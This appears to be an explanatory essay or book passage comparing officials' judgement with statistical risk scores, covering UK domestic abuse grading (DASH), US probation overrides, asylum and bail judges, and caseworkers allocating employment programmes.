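In 2009 chief police officers in England and Wales adopted a standard way of assessing victims of domestic abuse, called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence). A panel of police, academics and staff from a charity now called SafeLives wrote it, drawing on two older checklists developed from analyses of domestic homicides. Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023), in *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, found no published results from the pilots held before DASH was launched.

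The officer who attends a call asks the victim 27 questions. Some are about the incident, such as whether it caused an injury. Others are about whether the victim has tried to leave in the past year, whether the abuse is getting worse, and whether the abuser has a criminal record. The officer then chooses a risk grade. High means that serious harm could happen at any time, medium means that it is unlikely unless circumstances change, and standard means that nothing indicates it is likely.

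No formula connects the answers to the grade. SafeLives advises agencies other than the police to treat 14 "yes" answers on DASH as high risk. Some police forces have adopted this threshold, although DASH had no cut-off score under national guidance. Myhill and colleagues found no published evidence for the threshold. The forms they analysed, all from one force, averaged 4.4 "yes" answers.

A case graded high risk normally goes to a panel of local agencies, which draws up a plan to protect the victim. In some forces a specialist sets or reviews the grade, so it is not always one officer's judgement.

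Police forces use the grades very differently. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Ivandic and Kirchmaier, 2020) cites a 2014 police inspectorate report with figures for 28 forces. Ten graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk, and three graded more than 80% as high risk. Some areas may have more dangerous abusers than others, but that is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

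### Grades and later violence

Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes?*, compared the grades with later crimes in a large metropolitan police force in the UK. They studied 41,570 incidents between current or former partners, each the couple's first in at least two years. They defined serious harm as a violent or sexual offence at least as grave as an assault with injury. The police recorded such an offence against the same victim within the following year in 5.6% of cases.

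Officers graded 76% of the cases standard, 20% medium and 3.7% high. The published percentages imply that serious harm followed about 5% of standard grades, 7.5% of medium grades and 9% of high grades. The rate of serious harm rose with the grade, but the differences were small, and the grades had an AUC of only 0.544. Of the victims who went on to suffer serious harm, officers had graded 67% standard and 5.7% high.

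A statistical model using the answers to 12 of the 27 questions had an AUC of 0.596, which is better than the officers' but still poor. More complex models did no better. The officers had the same answers and had usually met the victim, but any private information they gained did not make up the difference. Turner and colleagues estimate that if the model flagged as many cases as officers did, it would catch about 40 more of the roughly 1,800 victims seriously harmed in a year. The estimate is rough because it assumes officers catch 8.6% of these cases, while the main results give 5.7%.

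Like the professionals in the burglary test, officers seem to have relied on the wrong facts. Their grades depended most on how frightened the victim was, which the model did not include, and on whether the abuse was getting worse. The abuser's criminal record and problems with drugs, alcohol or mental health were better predictors, though still weak ones.

Many of the answers were also wrong. The force's own files, which policy required officers to check, showed that the abuser had a criminal record in 52% of cases where the form recorded none and 76% of cases where the answer was "not known".

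Protection could explain some of the apparent false alarms. Suppose that half of the victims graded high would have suffered serious harm without help, instead of the 9% who did. Even on this generous assumption, officers would have given a high grade to only about a quarter of the victims in danger, and the AUC would be about 0.65.

Turner and colleagues doubt that police action makes much difference. When they added to the model whether the police had charged the abuser, or how else the case had ended, the AUC of the officers' grades rose only from 0.544 to 0.545. But police probably charge the more dangerous abusers, which could hide a deterrent effect. A 2025 policy brief from the London School of Economics' Centre for Economic Performance reports that criminal charges cut repeat violence by 40% compared with the average rate.

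### Criminal histories

Grogger and colleagues studied 165,064 calls to Greater Manchester Police about partners or former partners between 2014 and 2018. They counted a forecast of high risk as correct if, within a year, police recorded another incident between the same two people that involved a sexual offence or violence with injury. Such an incident followed 11.8% of calls.

The number of earlier calls was itself informative. Such an incident followed 6.7% of couples' first calls, 10.7% of second calls and 28.8% of calls from the eighth onwards. Grogger and colleagues therefore trained random forests on two years of police records about the victim, the abuser and the couple, and compared them with forests trained on the DASH answers. They set the models in the table to treat a missed attack as about ten times as bad as a false alarm, and tested them on 16,203 calls that the models had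 not seen:

| Forecast | Calls flagged as high risk | Violence after a flagged call | Violence after other calls | Violent cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' grades | 1,380 | 15.6% | 11.5% | 1,702 |
| Model using DASH | 7,947 | 16.2% | 7.7% | 633 |
| Model using criminal histories | 7,299 | 18.3% | 6.5% | 583 |
| Model using both | 7,107 | 18.9% | 6.3% | 575 |

Officers' grades were wrong in 17.7% of cases, whereas calling nobody high risk would have been wrong in 11.8%. When the outcome is rare, however, a useless forecast can easily be more accurate, as happened with HART. The small difference in violence between the calls officers graded high and the rest is stronger evidence against the grades than this comparison.

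The models missed far fewer violent cases partly because they flagged nearly half of all calls. No force could give intensive protection to that many people. But violence also followed a larger share of the calls the criminal history model flagged than of those the officers flagged, even though the model flagged five times as many.

Adding DASH to the criminal histories improved the forecasts very little. But the officers' grade was one of the three most useful predictors in the DASH model, which could also use the answers. The most useful was whether the abuser had been in trouble with the police.

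The Centre for Economic Performance brief reports that models using criminal histories can cut the error rate to as low as 6.1%. This rate covers only the calls that a model predicted would not lead to violence. The version that produced it flagged 52% of calls and misclassified 46% of all calls.

Grogger and colleagues retrained the models without the cases that officers had graded high, to see whether protection had distorted the results. The results hardly changed. This suggests that the models don't depend on those cases, but it doesn't show how many of the officers' high grades would have been correct if nobody had intervened. A later version of the paper, by Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2021), reached the same main conclusions.

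Criminal histories also have a practical advantage, because a call handler could use them to set priorities while the caller is still on the phone, whereas an officer can complete DASH only after arriving. Grogger and colleagues suggest using criminal histories as a first screen, then a more sensitive test to pick out the false alarms. They tried DASH as the second test, but the resulting model predicted violence in very few cases.

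### Answers that depend on the officer

Myhill and colleagues examined whether DASH forms record the same facts regardless of who fills them in. They analysed all 118,512 forms that about 3,000 officers in one English force completed between March 2018 and April 2021. For each question, they estimated how much of the variation in answers was associated with the officer rather than the case:

| Question or total | Share of variation associated with the officer |
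|---|---|
| Did this incident cause an injury? | 7% |
| Is the victim pregnant, or has she had a baby recently? | 8% |
| Is the abuser controlling or very jealous? | 17% |
| Has the abuser ever tried to strangle or choke the victim? | 20% |
| Does the abuser do or say sexual things that hurt the victim? | 29% |
| Has the abuser hurt anyone else? | 32% |
| Total number of "yes" answers | 17% |

In most surveys, interviewers account for only about 1.5% to 3.2% of the variation. But officers' cases were not a random sample, so some of the differences between officers may arise because they work in different areas or on different shifts. The first two questions give a rough idea of how much, since an officer has little influence over whether a victim is injured or pregnant. If caseloads differ no more on the other questions, much of the remaining variation must come from how officers ask the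 questions and record the answers.

The forms do not distinguish a "no" from a question the officer never asked. Answers to later questions tended to depend more on the officer, possibly because some officers or victims gave up partway through.

Researchers also spent about 580 hours with officers in six other forces. One officer asked a victim, "he doesn't control you, does he?" Another asked whether the abuser was "skint" instead of asking about financial dependence. A third recorded "no" for controlling behaviour after a woman said that, to keep the peace, she did what her partner wanted. The same officer recorded "no" for strangulation after the woman described her partner gripping and squeezing her throat. Myhill and colleagues chose to concentrate on bad practice and say they also saw careful, sympathetic interviews, so these examples cannot show how common the problems are.

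Some officers chose a grade for its consequences. In one case, officers thought the risk was low but graded it medium so that the family would get bereavement support. Another officer admitted making an incident sound low risk in the write-up to prove that it was not really domestic abuse. Neither grade was an honest forecast, and an agency's records don't show whether a grade was chosen this way or was a real misjudgement.

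An officer's questioning can also improve the information recorded on the form. In a preliminary analysis, Turner and colleagues found that some officers' grades predicted harm better than others', and that the answers on those officers' forms were also more predictive. Skilled officers may be better both at getting victims to talk and at judging what they hear. A formula based on DASH would still depend on officers who can get victims to talk.

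Criminal histories do not depend on the interview, but they are also incomplete. Myhill and colleagues warn that officers under-record controlling behaviour compared with physical assault. A model trained on police records will therefore be worse at finding victims whose partners control them without often hitting them.

### The replacement for DASH

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, developed a replacement called the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA). According to the College, DARA has 18 questions and no score, so the officer must still choose the grade. Many of the questions ask how often something happens rather than whether it happens.

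In pilots, officers using DARA recorded controlling behaviour more often. Police Professional's *Officers better equipped to spot controlling behaviour* reports a 38% increase in the proportion of officers who reached the same decision on risk as an expert. Police Professional's *Five forces to test new domestic abuse risk assessment tool* gives agreement in the West Midlands as 53% before the pilot and 73% during it. This rise of 20 percentage points is a relative increase of 38%, so both reports may describe the same result. Officers agreed with the expert more often, but the figures do not show that the officers or the expert predicted violence well.

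Police chiefs decided in 2022 that forces should switch to DARA, but in August 2025 the BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says* reported that 20 of the 39 forces that answered its enquiries still used DASH. Some may have been using both. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* recommends DARA for the first assessment and notes that forces sometimes use DASH for a second. SafeLives recommends that community and specialist services keep DASH.

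Jess Phillips, the minister responsible for policy on violence against women, told the BBC that DASH "doesn't work" but that agencies had to make the best of it until something better was available. The government commissioned SafeLives, the charity behind DASH, to do an initial review of how agencies handle risk in domestic abuse cases. The New Statesman (2025) objected that SafeLives should not be assessing a system built around DASH. The Home Office replied that DASH itself was not under formal review. SafeLives has called for urgent reform and points out that DASH has never had a government-led review.

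Tori Olphin, a data scientist and former police officer, worked with Thames Valley Police to develop a statistical alternative that uses a much wider range of police data. In its guidance, the College of Policing describes purely statistical grading as more accurate than unstructured judgement but unable to take account of the context of a case. The College accepts that statistical models could inform decisions, but it does not believe that existing ones can replace the interview or fully replace professional judgement. The poor results for DASH show that giving officers a questionnaire does not guarantee accurate judgement.

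### Overrides in US federal probation

With DASH, the police officer decides the grade from the start. In US federal probation, a score assigns people to one of four levels and the officer may override it, so researchers can use the records to check directly whether the officer's change improved the forecast. Cohen and colleagues examined 259,571 people under supervision whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the score for 27,480 of them, or 10.6%.

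About 45% of these overrides followed the policy on sex offences, 7% followed other policies and 48% were discretionary. Only about 250 people moved to a lower level. Under the sex offence policy, 93% of those overridden went to the highest level, whatever their score. Most discretionary overrides moved people up by one level.

The table gives the share of overridden people whom police arrested for a new offence within two years. The first figure in each pair is for people whose score put them at that level, and the second is for people at that level after the override:

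| Level | All overrides | Discretionary overrides | Sex offence policy overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% / 9.7% | 7.4% / 9.7% | 6.5% / none |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% / 7.5% | 20.6% / 7.6% | 16.2% / 6.6% |
| Moderate | 27.9% / 16.9% | 29.3% / 18.1% | 25.0% / 10.8% |
| High | 18.2% / 16.9% | 18.8% / 21.7% | too few / 13.8% |
| AUC | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.51 |

Only 33 of these people scored in the high group, so the first figures in that row are unreliable. At the other levels, re-arrest rose steeply with the score. After the overrides, the levels were much less informative. For example, people placed at low/moderate by a discretionary override had a re-arrest rate of 7.6%, almost the same as the rate for those originally scored as low risk.

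The fall in AUC from 0.67 to 0.56 overstates officers' mistakes because it includes the sex offence policy, which put nearly everyone at the same level. The fall from 0.67 to 0.63 is the better measure of officers' own judgement. These figures also exclude the 89% of people whose level did not change, so forecasts across the whole caseload worsened less.

Officers nevertheless seem to have picked people who were slightly riskier than their scores suggested, but not nearly risky enough to justify moving them up a whole level. Cohen and colleagues matched overridden people with others of similar age, background and score whom officers had left at their original level. Among people given discretionary overrides, 7.4% of those originally scored as low risk, 20.6% of those scored as low/moderate and 29.3% of those scored as moderate were re-arrested. The regression results imply rates of about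 7%, 17% and 27% for the same groups in the comparison sample. In an earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments, overridden people reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original level.

The paper emphasises that the odds of re-arrest were about half as high for people with discretionary overrides as for matched people without them. But this compares people who were at the same risk level after the override. Someone an officer moved from low to moderate will usually be less risky than someone who scored moderate, so the result is mostly another sign that the moves were too large.

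Officers' written reasons help explain this. Drug or alcohol problems were the most common reason, cited in 25% of the discretionary overrides with recorded reasons. More than half of the reasons concerned facts that the score already included, such as criminal history or employment, so officers were counting them twice. Others concerned workload. A person with an electronic tag may need more of an officer's time without being more likely to offend, so re-arrest is not a fair test of an override made for that reason.

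### Closer supervision and rare crimes

Supervision could have prevented some of the offences that officers expected. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall re-arrest rate of overridden people was 15.0% whether they were grouped by score or by final level. This does not answer the objection, because both groupings contain the same people and their overall rates would therefore match however well supervision worked.

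If the typical move from low to low/moderate risk had been correct, about 17% of the people moved would have been re-arrested without closer supervision. The actual rate was 7.6%, so closer supervision would have had to prevent more than half of the expected arrests. That is possible, but the records contain no evidence of it. Closer supervision can also increase arrests by uncovering more offending, though the study excluded arrests for breaking the rules of supervision.

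Another objection is that officers may care less about arrests in general than about rare, grave crimes. Most people would accept many unnecessary visits to prevent one rape, and an arrest for shoplifting is little evidence of whether the visits were worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues counted arrests for any felony or misdemeanour, so their results cannot show whether the people moved up were more likely to commit the crimes officers feared.

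This is a serious limitation for the sex offence policy. However, federal research cited in the paper found that the score does predict violent offending among people convicted of sex offences, and that many of them are re-arrested less often than other people under supervision. An agency especially worried about sexual violence could supervise more people closely, but it would still need to know who was most likely to commit it. Giving nearly everyone convicted of a sex offence the same high level does not identify those people, and it takes up officers' time. Federal policy now requires officers to finish a thorough background investigation before assigning a level.

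The same objection applies to DASH, since officers may be thinking of murder when they grade a case. England and Wales had 108 domestic homicides in the year to March 2024, according to the BBC, so one force's records would contain far too few for a good test. But Turner and colleagues cite two studies in which DASH grades predicted homicide poorly. Their own study measured serious harm, which is much closer to what officers fear than an arrest for any offence, and the grades predicted that badly too.

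### Overrides in Canada and Ohio

Cohen and colleagues summarise several studies of similar scores. Two of these, by Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, each covered about 26,000 Canadian adults and found that overrides made forecasts less accurate. In the first, officers overrode the score for 35% of people convicted of sex offences and 15% of others. In the second, overrides reduced accuracy for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people.

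A smaller Canadian study by Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdóttir bears more directly on the objection about rare crimes. It followed 388 young people, of whom 204 had committed sex offences. Officers had overridden the score, always upwards, for 74% of those who had committed sex offences and 42% of the others. The overrides made forecasts less accurate for violent and sexual reoffending as well as for non-violent crime. The sample was small and there were few new sexual offences, so the result is suggestive at best, but it does not support the idea that officers were better at spotting the most serious risks.

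Excessive caution by officers, which agencies may encourage, cannot be the only explanation for these results. In a study by Guay and Parent of 3,646 Canadian adults, officers moved 144 people to a lower risk level and only 93 to a higher one, yet the AUC among overridden people still fell.

McCafferty's study of 11,008 young people in Ohio was more favourable to officers. They overrode 7% of scores, and the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. With so few overrides, a small loss would have been hard to detect across the whole group. Override rates also varied between counties, so a young person's risk level could depend on where they lived.

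None of these studies found that overrides improved the forecasts, but Cohen and colleagues do not recommend banning them. Officers who could not override a score might ignore it, or change their answers to get the level they wanted, as some did with DASH. Developers of such scores suggest overriding no more than 10% of them, perhaps only 2% or 3%. No study has established the best rate, which must depend on how often officers learn something decisive that the score omits.

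### Hiring managers

Private companies provide similar evidence. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still choose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. New workers stayed about 15% longer after a firm introduced the test.

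Hoffman, Kahn and Li then compared managers who had similar applicants but followed the test to different degrees. Those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. This comparison avoids one weakness of the probation records, because the firms did not supervise people more closely if they were hired against the test's advice. But managers chose how often to make exceptions, and those who made many may have differed in other ways, for instance by running less pleasant workplaces. Managers may also want more from a new worker than long service.

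## Judges who receive cases by rotation

A probation officer who overrides many scores may have more difficult people to supervise than colleagues do, and an agency can seldom rule this out from its records. Many courts avoid this problem by assigning cases in rotation or at random, usually to spread the work evenly. If nobody considers the merits when assigning a case, each judge receives roughly the same mix of strong and weak cases, even in ways that don't appear in the files. A large gap between two judges' decisions must then come from the judges.

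Each judge needs enough cases for chance differences between caseloads to average out. If a court grants 40% of claims, judges who apply identical standards to 100 random cases each will nearly all grant between 30% and 50%. The judges must also have sat in the same court at the same time, since rotation does not balance cases across cities or years.

### Asylum decisions

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) applied this reasoning to US immigration courts, which assign nearly all asylum cases without regard to their merits. It covered decisions from January 2000 to August 2004 on applicants from 15 countries whose nationals often won asylum. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, and another in the same building granted it to 88%. In New York, judges' grant rates for the 15 countries combined ranged from 6% to 91%, with an average of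 52%.

About a third of the judges in New York, Los Angeles and Miami had grant rates more than 50% above or below their own court's average. Because this threshold is relative, it takes a smaller difference in percentage points to exceed it where the average is low. In Miami, where the average was 23%, a judge who granted 38% of claims counted as an outlier. The most extreme grant rates would stand out by any standard, though.

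Differences between cities are harder to interpret. Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando, but the two courts may have received different kinds of claim.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be the fair one, if the other judges refuse too many people. The figures measure noise but cannot show which judges are biased.

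Asylum officers, who decide many claims before those claims reach a court, agree much more closely in some offices than in others. Two regional offices granted asylum at similar rates, 35% and 38%. In the first, 6% of officers had grant rates that differed from the office average by more than 50%, compared with 35% of officers in the second. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that training, supervision and quality checks could explain why some offices were so consistent.

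The spread among judges has not narrowed since. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) lists judges' grant rates for the six years to August 2025, which ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These are the extremes among dozens of judges, and a court with more judges will usually have a wider range. Some judges also hear specialised types of case, as TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) notes, which weakens comparisons between judges.

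A six-year average also mixes judges who sat at different times. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), the national grant rate fell from more than 50% early in the decade to 5.5% in June 2026. A judge appointed late in that period would have a low average grant rate even if they applied the same standards as everyone else. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters refused a larger share at the end than at the start.

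If grant rates stay this low, judges will agree more often simply because they refuse nearly everyone.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers can check the outcome of a bail decision only for defendants whom the judge releases, which is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose a strict judge sees 100 defendants with identical records and releases 60, of whom nine (15%) miss court. A formula built from these results would predict that six of the 40 detained defendants (15%) would also have missed court.

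That prediction is right if the judge chose whom to detain more or less at random. But perhaps the judge detained those who seemed drunk or confused, and 16 of the 40 would have missed court. The strict judge's records would be the same in both cases.

Now suppose that another 100 similar defendants go by rotation to a lenient judge:

| Judge | Released | Missed court | Rate among those released | Possible total if everyone had been released |
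|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 9 | 15% | 9 to 49 |
| Lenient | 90 | 19 | 21% | 19 to 29 |

Only ten outcomes are unknown for the lenient judge, so the range is much narrower. This judge released 30 more people than the strict judge, which led to ten more missed court dates, a rate of 33%. The strict judge must therefore have been detaining people who were riskier than their records suggested.

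Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used lenient judges in this way to test an algorithm on bail cases in New York City. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, so every outcome was known. The algorithm then chose the riskiest of these to detain, until its release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. In a court like the one in the table, but with more varied records, it would detain 30 of the 90 defendants released by the lenient judge. The researchers would then compare the remaining 60 with the 60 released by the strict judge.

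"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of people in jail by about 42% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court, which the model was built to predict. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, this risk was the only legal basis for the decision in New York City's non-felony cases. Lenient judges' cases can be used to test a rule that detains more people than those judges did, but not one that releases people they detained, so the 42% estimate also needed assumptions about some detained defendants.

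Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions and concluded that a key problem was judges' tendency to treat noise as useful information. But a judge who seems to forecast badly may have other aims, or may know something that the data omit. The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test that allows for both possibilities and checks whether accurate forecasts could still have produced a judge's decisions (UChicago Crime Lab, 2024). Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that, across 758,027 New York decisions, at least 32% of judges failed the test. The true share may be higher, because a judge who forecasts badly can still pass.

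### Overrides of a bail score

Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm after New York's judges had made their decisions, so the judges never saw its predictions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025) examines judges who saw a score and could reject the recommendation based on it. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The score adds up points for facts such as age and previous arrests. Judges detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

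By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant would miss court or that police would arrest the defendant for a new crime before the case ended. A strict judge can keep misconduct down just by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

1. They recorded the share of defendants the judge released, and the misconduct rate among them.
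2. They moved the score's cut-off until the algorithm would release the same share. A judge who ranks defendants just as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more or fewer of them, will then have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.
3. They estimated the misconduct rate if everyone below that cut-off had gone free. Judges had detained some of these people, so their outcomes were missing. For each of the 62 judges, the researchers plotted the share of the group that the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended a straight line through the points to a release rate of 100%.
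4. They subtracted the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate from the judge's actual rate. A positive result means that the judge did worse.

In the table above, extending a line through the two judges' rates of 15% and 21% gives a rate of about 23% if everyone went free. With real judges, the researchers repeated the third step for many cut-offs and adjusted for the shift and the date, because judges on the same shift drew from the same pool of cases.

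On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random.

The last figure is much less certain than the others. Its margin of error is about 42% to 97%, so the data fit anything from a large minority of judges to nearly all of them. The comparison with the algorithm is more certain, since the low end of its range is about 78%.

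The study also estimates that if the city had released everyone, the misconduct rate would have been 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people whom judges did release. This suggests that the judges, as a group, were poor at choosing whom to detain. It doesn't establish that the people they detained were safer than those they released, because the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point and the gap could easily be due to chance.

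### What set the better judges apart

Judges' performance was fairly stable, so the better judges were not just lucky. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for chance. The estimates for individual judges were still too imprecise to show exactly who belonged in the top 10%, so the researchers put judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm in one group and everyone else in another. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm in the first group and 1.5 points lower in the second.

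Years of experience did not distinguish the groups, and neither did gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree, a past job as a prosecutor, or how often the judge overrode the score. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this result only just reached statistical significance. With eight characteristics tested, one such result could easily arise by chance.

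The better and weaker judges used the recorded facts in almost the same way. As Goldberg did with psychologists, Angelova and colleagues built models that imitated the judges' decisions using the facts in the score. The weaker judges did worse than the models of them, as did most of Goldberg's psychologists. The better judges did better than their models, which suggests that they made good use of private information.

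Most of that information was on paper. Judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. The report included facts that the score ignored, such as signs of mental illness or a threat to a victim. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, even though such factors helped predict misconduct.

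However, these differences account for little of the gap. The facts the researchers could code from the reports explained about one of the weaker judges' 3.5 points and almost none of the better judges' advantage. The case for good private information therefore rests largely on what the models could not explain.

Better judges also set different release conditions. They were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision or treatment prevented some misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage came from helping people after release rather than from predicting who was dangerous.

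Weaker judges reacted more to striking recent cases. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a killing, a rape or another grave crime while on pretrial release. Such a case is almost no help in predicting how the next defendant will behave, and a different judge had usually made the original decision to release. Yet weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, before returning to normal. The better judges' rate hardly changed. The misconduct rate across all judges barely changed after such cases, so the extra caution seems to have achieved little.

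### Testing the assumptions

The main results depend on the line used to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from zero, if every detained defendant would have misbehaved, to 98%, if every one would have behaved well.

Rotation narrows this range because some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line does not have to extend far. Angelova and colleagues also stopped the line at the most lenient judge for each cut-off and assumed the best or worst about the few people left. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Curved lines gave similar results.

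Release rates in this city ranged from about 70% to more than 95% across judges, but the misconduct rate among the people released did not rise with the release rate. This pattern is visible without extending the line. If strict judges were good at picking out dangerous defendants, the people they released should have had a lower misconduct rate than those lenient judges released, as in the example of the two judges.

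The other main assumption is that judges were trying to prevent misconduct. Comparing them at their own release rates removes the effect of general caution. This matters because, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains, a judge's mistakes are visible only after a lenient decision. Albright (2024) found that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases, perhaps because they could point to the advice if something went wrong.

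Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only violent arrests and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. In the weighted version, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Caution about particular people, such as those whose next offence might be violent, therefore does not explain the results. Concern for racial fairness does not explain them either, since judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

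A more complex model lowered misconduct by 0.4 points more than the algorithm did, and it outperformed an estimated 95% of judges. But the hearings gave judges little chance to gather information themselves. Officers who can question a suspect or telephone a relative might do better, although Durham's custody officers had these opportunities and did not outperform HART.

A court would gain by letting only the best judges override the score, but the findings show that these judges are hard to identify. More experienced judges are not reliably better, and an average of about 600 cases per judge was too few to tell reliably who the best were.

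### Judges as short decision trees

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied how complicated bail decisions are, not how accurate. They used 22,361 cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case, a magistrate chose between setting cash bail and releasing someone on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance. For each of 21 magistrates, they looked for a decision tree that reached the same decisions using at most five questions in a row, about facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases.

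The best decision tree for the typical magistrate matched 78% of decisions. The researchers then removed the cases that none of a magistrate's best trees could predict, about 18% of the total. After that, a short tree matched at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Always guessing cash bail would have matched 82.5% of decisions across the whole court, but would have missed every personal bond.

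Manchanda and colleagues describe the removed cases as noise. They read the paperwork for 100 of them and found form errors, charges in other counties, and details that the database lacked. Form errors are noise, but the missing details are often the kind that call for judgement, so removing those cases makes magistrates' decisions look simpler than they are. In two family assault cases, for example, the database showed similar facts, but one victim had much worse injuries, and the magistrate set cash bail only in that case.

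The trees also do not show how the magistrates think, because trees that use different facts can fit the same decisions equally well. For one magistrate, 1,188 different trees had about the same fit. The study supports the conclusion that a few recorded facts are enough to reproduce most of these decisions, as earlier research on bail in the United Kingdom also found.

Each magistrate seems to have had a different simple rule. Decision trees built for one magistrate usually predicted another's decisions badly, and the trees for two of them predicted opposite decisions in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or under. In matched sets of similar cases, the same magistrate made the same decision 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how many of the matched defendants received cash bail.

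The study did not check whether the defendants later missed court or committed crimes, so a magistrate's rule could be simple and consistent but still wrong. Once someone has written the rule down, though, a court can test it against outcomes and compare it with a points score. The cases that no short tree could predict need a separate test, because in those cases a magistrate is most likely to know something the score leaves out.

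## Officials who allocate services and casework

In bail cases, a good forecast gives a judge much of what is needed to decide, because detention prevents nearly all missed court dates and is therefore most useful for the defendants most likely to miss one. An employment caseworker has a harder task because the people at greatest risk may not be the ones a programme helps most, as with the reminders to New York students.

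Suppose an employment office has two jobseekers and one place on each of two programmes. The table gives each person's chance of having a job in a year's time:

| | No programme | Computer course | Work placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker A | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Jobseeker B | 50% | 75% | 55% |

A is at greater risk than B. If the office considers the course its best programme and so gives it to A, leaving the placement for B, the expected number of jobs is 0.80 (0.25 + 0.55). Giving the placement to A and the course to B raises it to 1.05. With no programmes the figure would be 0.70, so the first allocation achieves less than a third of the possible gain, even though the office was right about who was at greater risk.

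Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, use "profiling" for a system that predicts only how a person would fare without help, which requires only records of how people fared without it. They use "targeting" for a system that also predicts how the person would fare on each programme. A targeting system recommends the programme r with the highest expected outcome, E[Y(r) | X], given the recorded facts X about the person.

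An office may also want to help the neediest people for their own sake. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, describes the value of giving someone a place as:

value = α × (1 − y₀) + (1 − α) × (y₁ − y₀)

Here y₀ is the person's chance of a job without the programme, y₁ is their chance with it, and α is the weight the office puts on need, from 0 to 1. If the office can offer only the place on the computer course, A's value is 0.80α + 0.05(1 − α) and B's is 0.50α + 0.25(1 − α). A should get the place if α is above 0.4, and B if it is below. Ranking people by risk is sure to be right at every value of α only if the benefit falls steadily as people's chances without help rise.

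*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) uses a model of housing allocation to show that, if need and benefit are unrelated, always serving the neediest household is no better than chance at finding the one that would gain most. The rule picks that household half the time when two apply and a tenth of the time when ten do. A caseworker who can judge benefit could therefore do much better than the rule.

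### Swiss jobseekers

Lechner and Smith (2003), in *What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?*, examined whether Swiss caseworkers could judge which programmes would benefit unemployed people. They compared the caseworkers' assignments in 1998 with random assignment and with a statistical rule based on people's recorded characteristics. In the version published in 2007, they reported that the caseworkers' choices led to roughly the same employment rate as random assignment would have. The statistical rule did substantially better, even when places were limited.

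Lechner and Smith used matching to estimate how people would have done on programmes they did not attend. For example, to estimate how people on a computer course would have done on a work placement, a researcher uses the employment rate of people with similar records who went on a placement. The main assumption is that people with the same records who went on different programmes did not differ in some unrecorded way that affected their chances of work.

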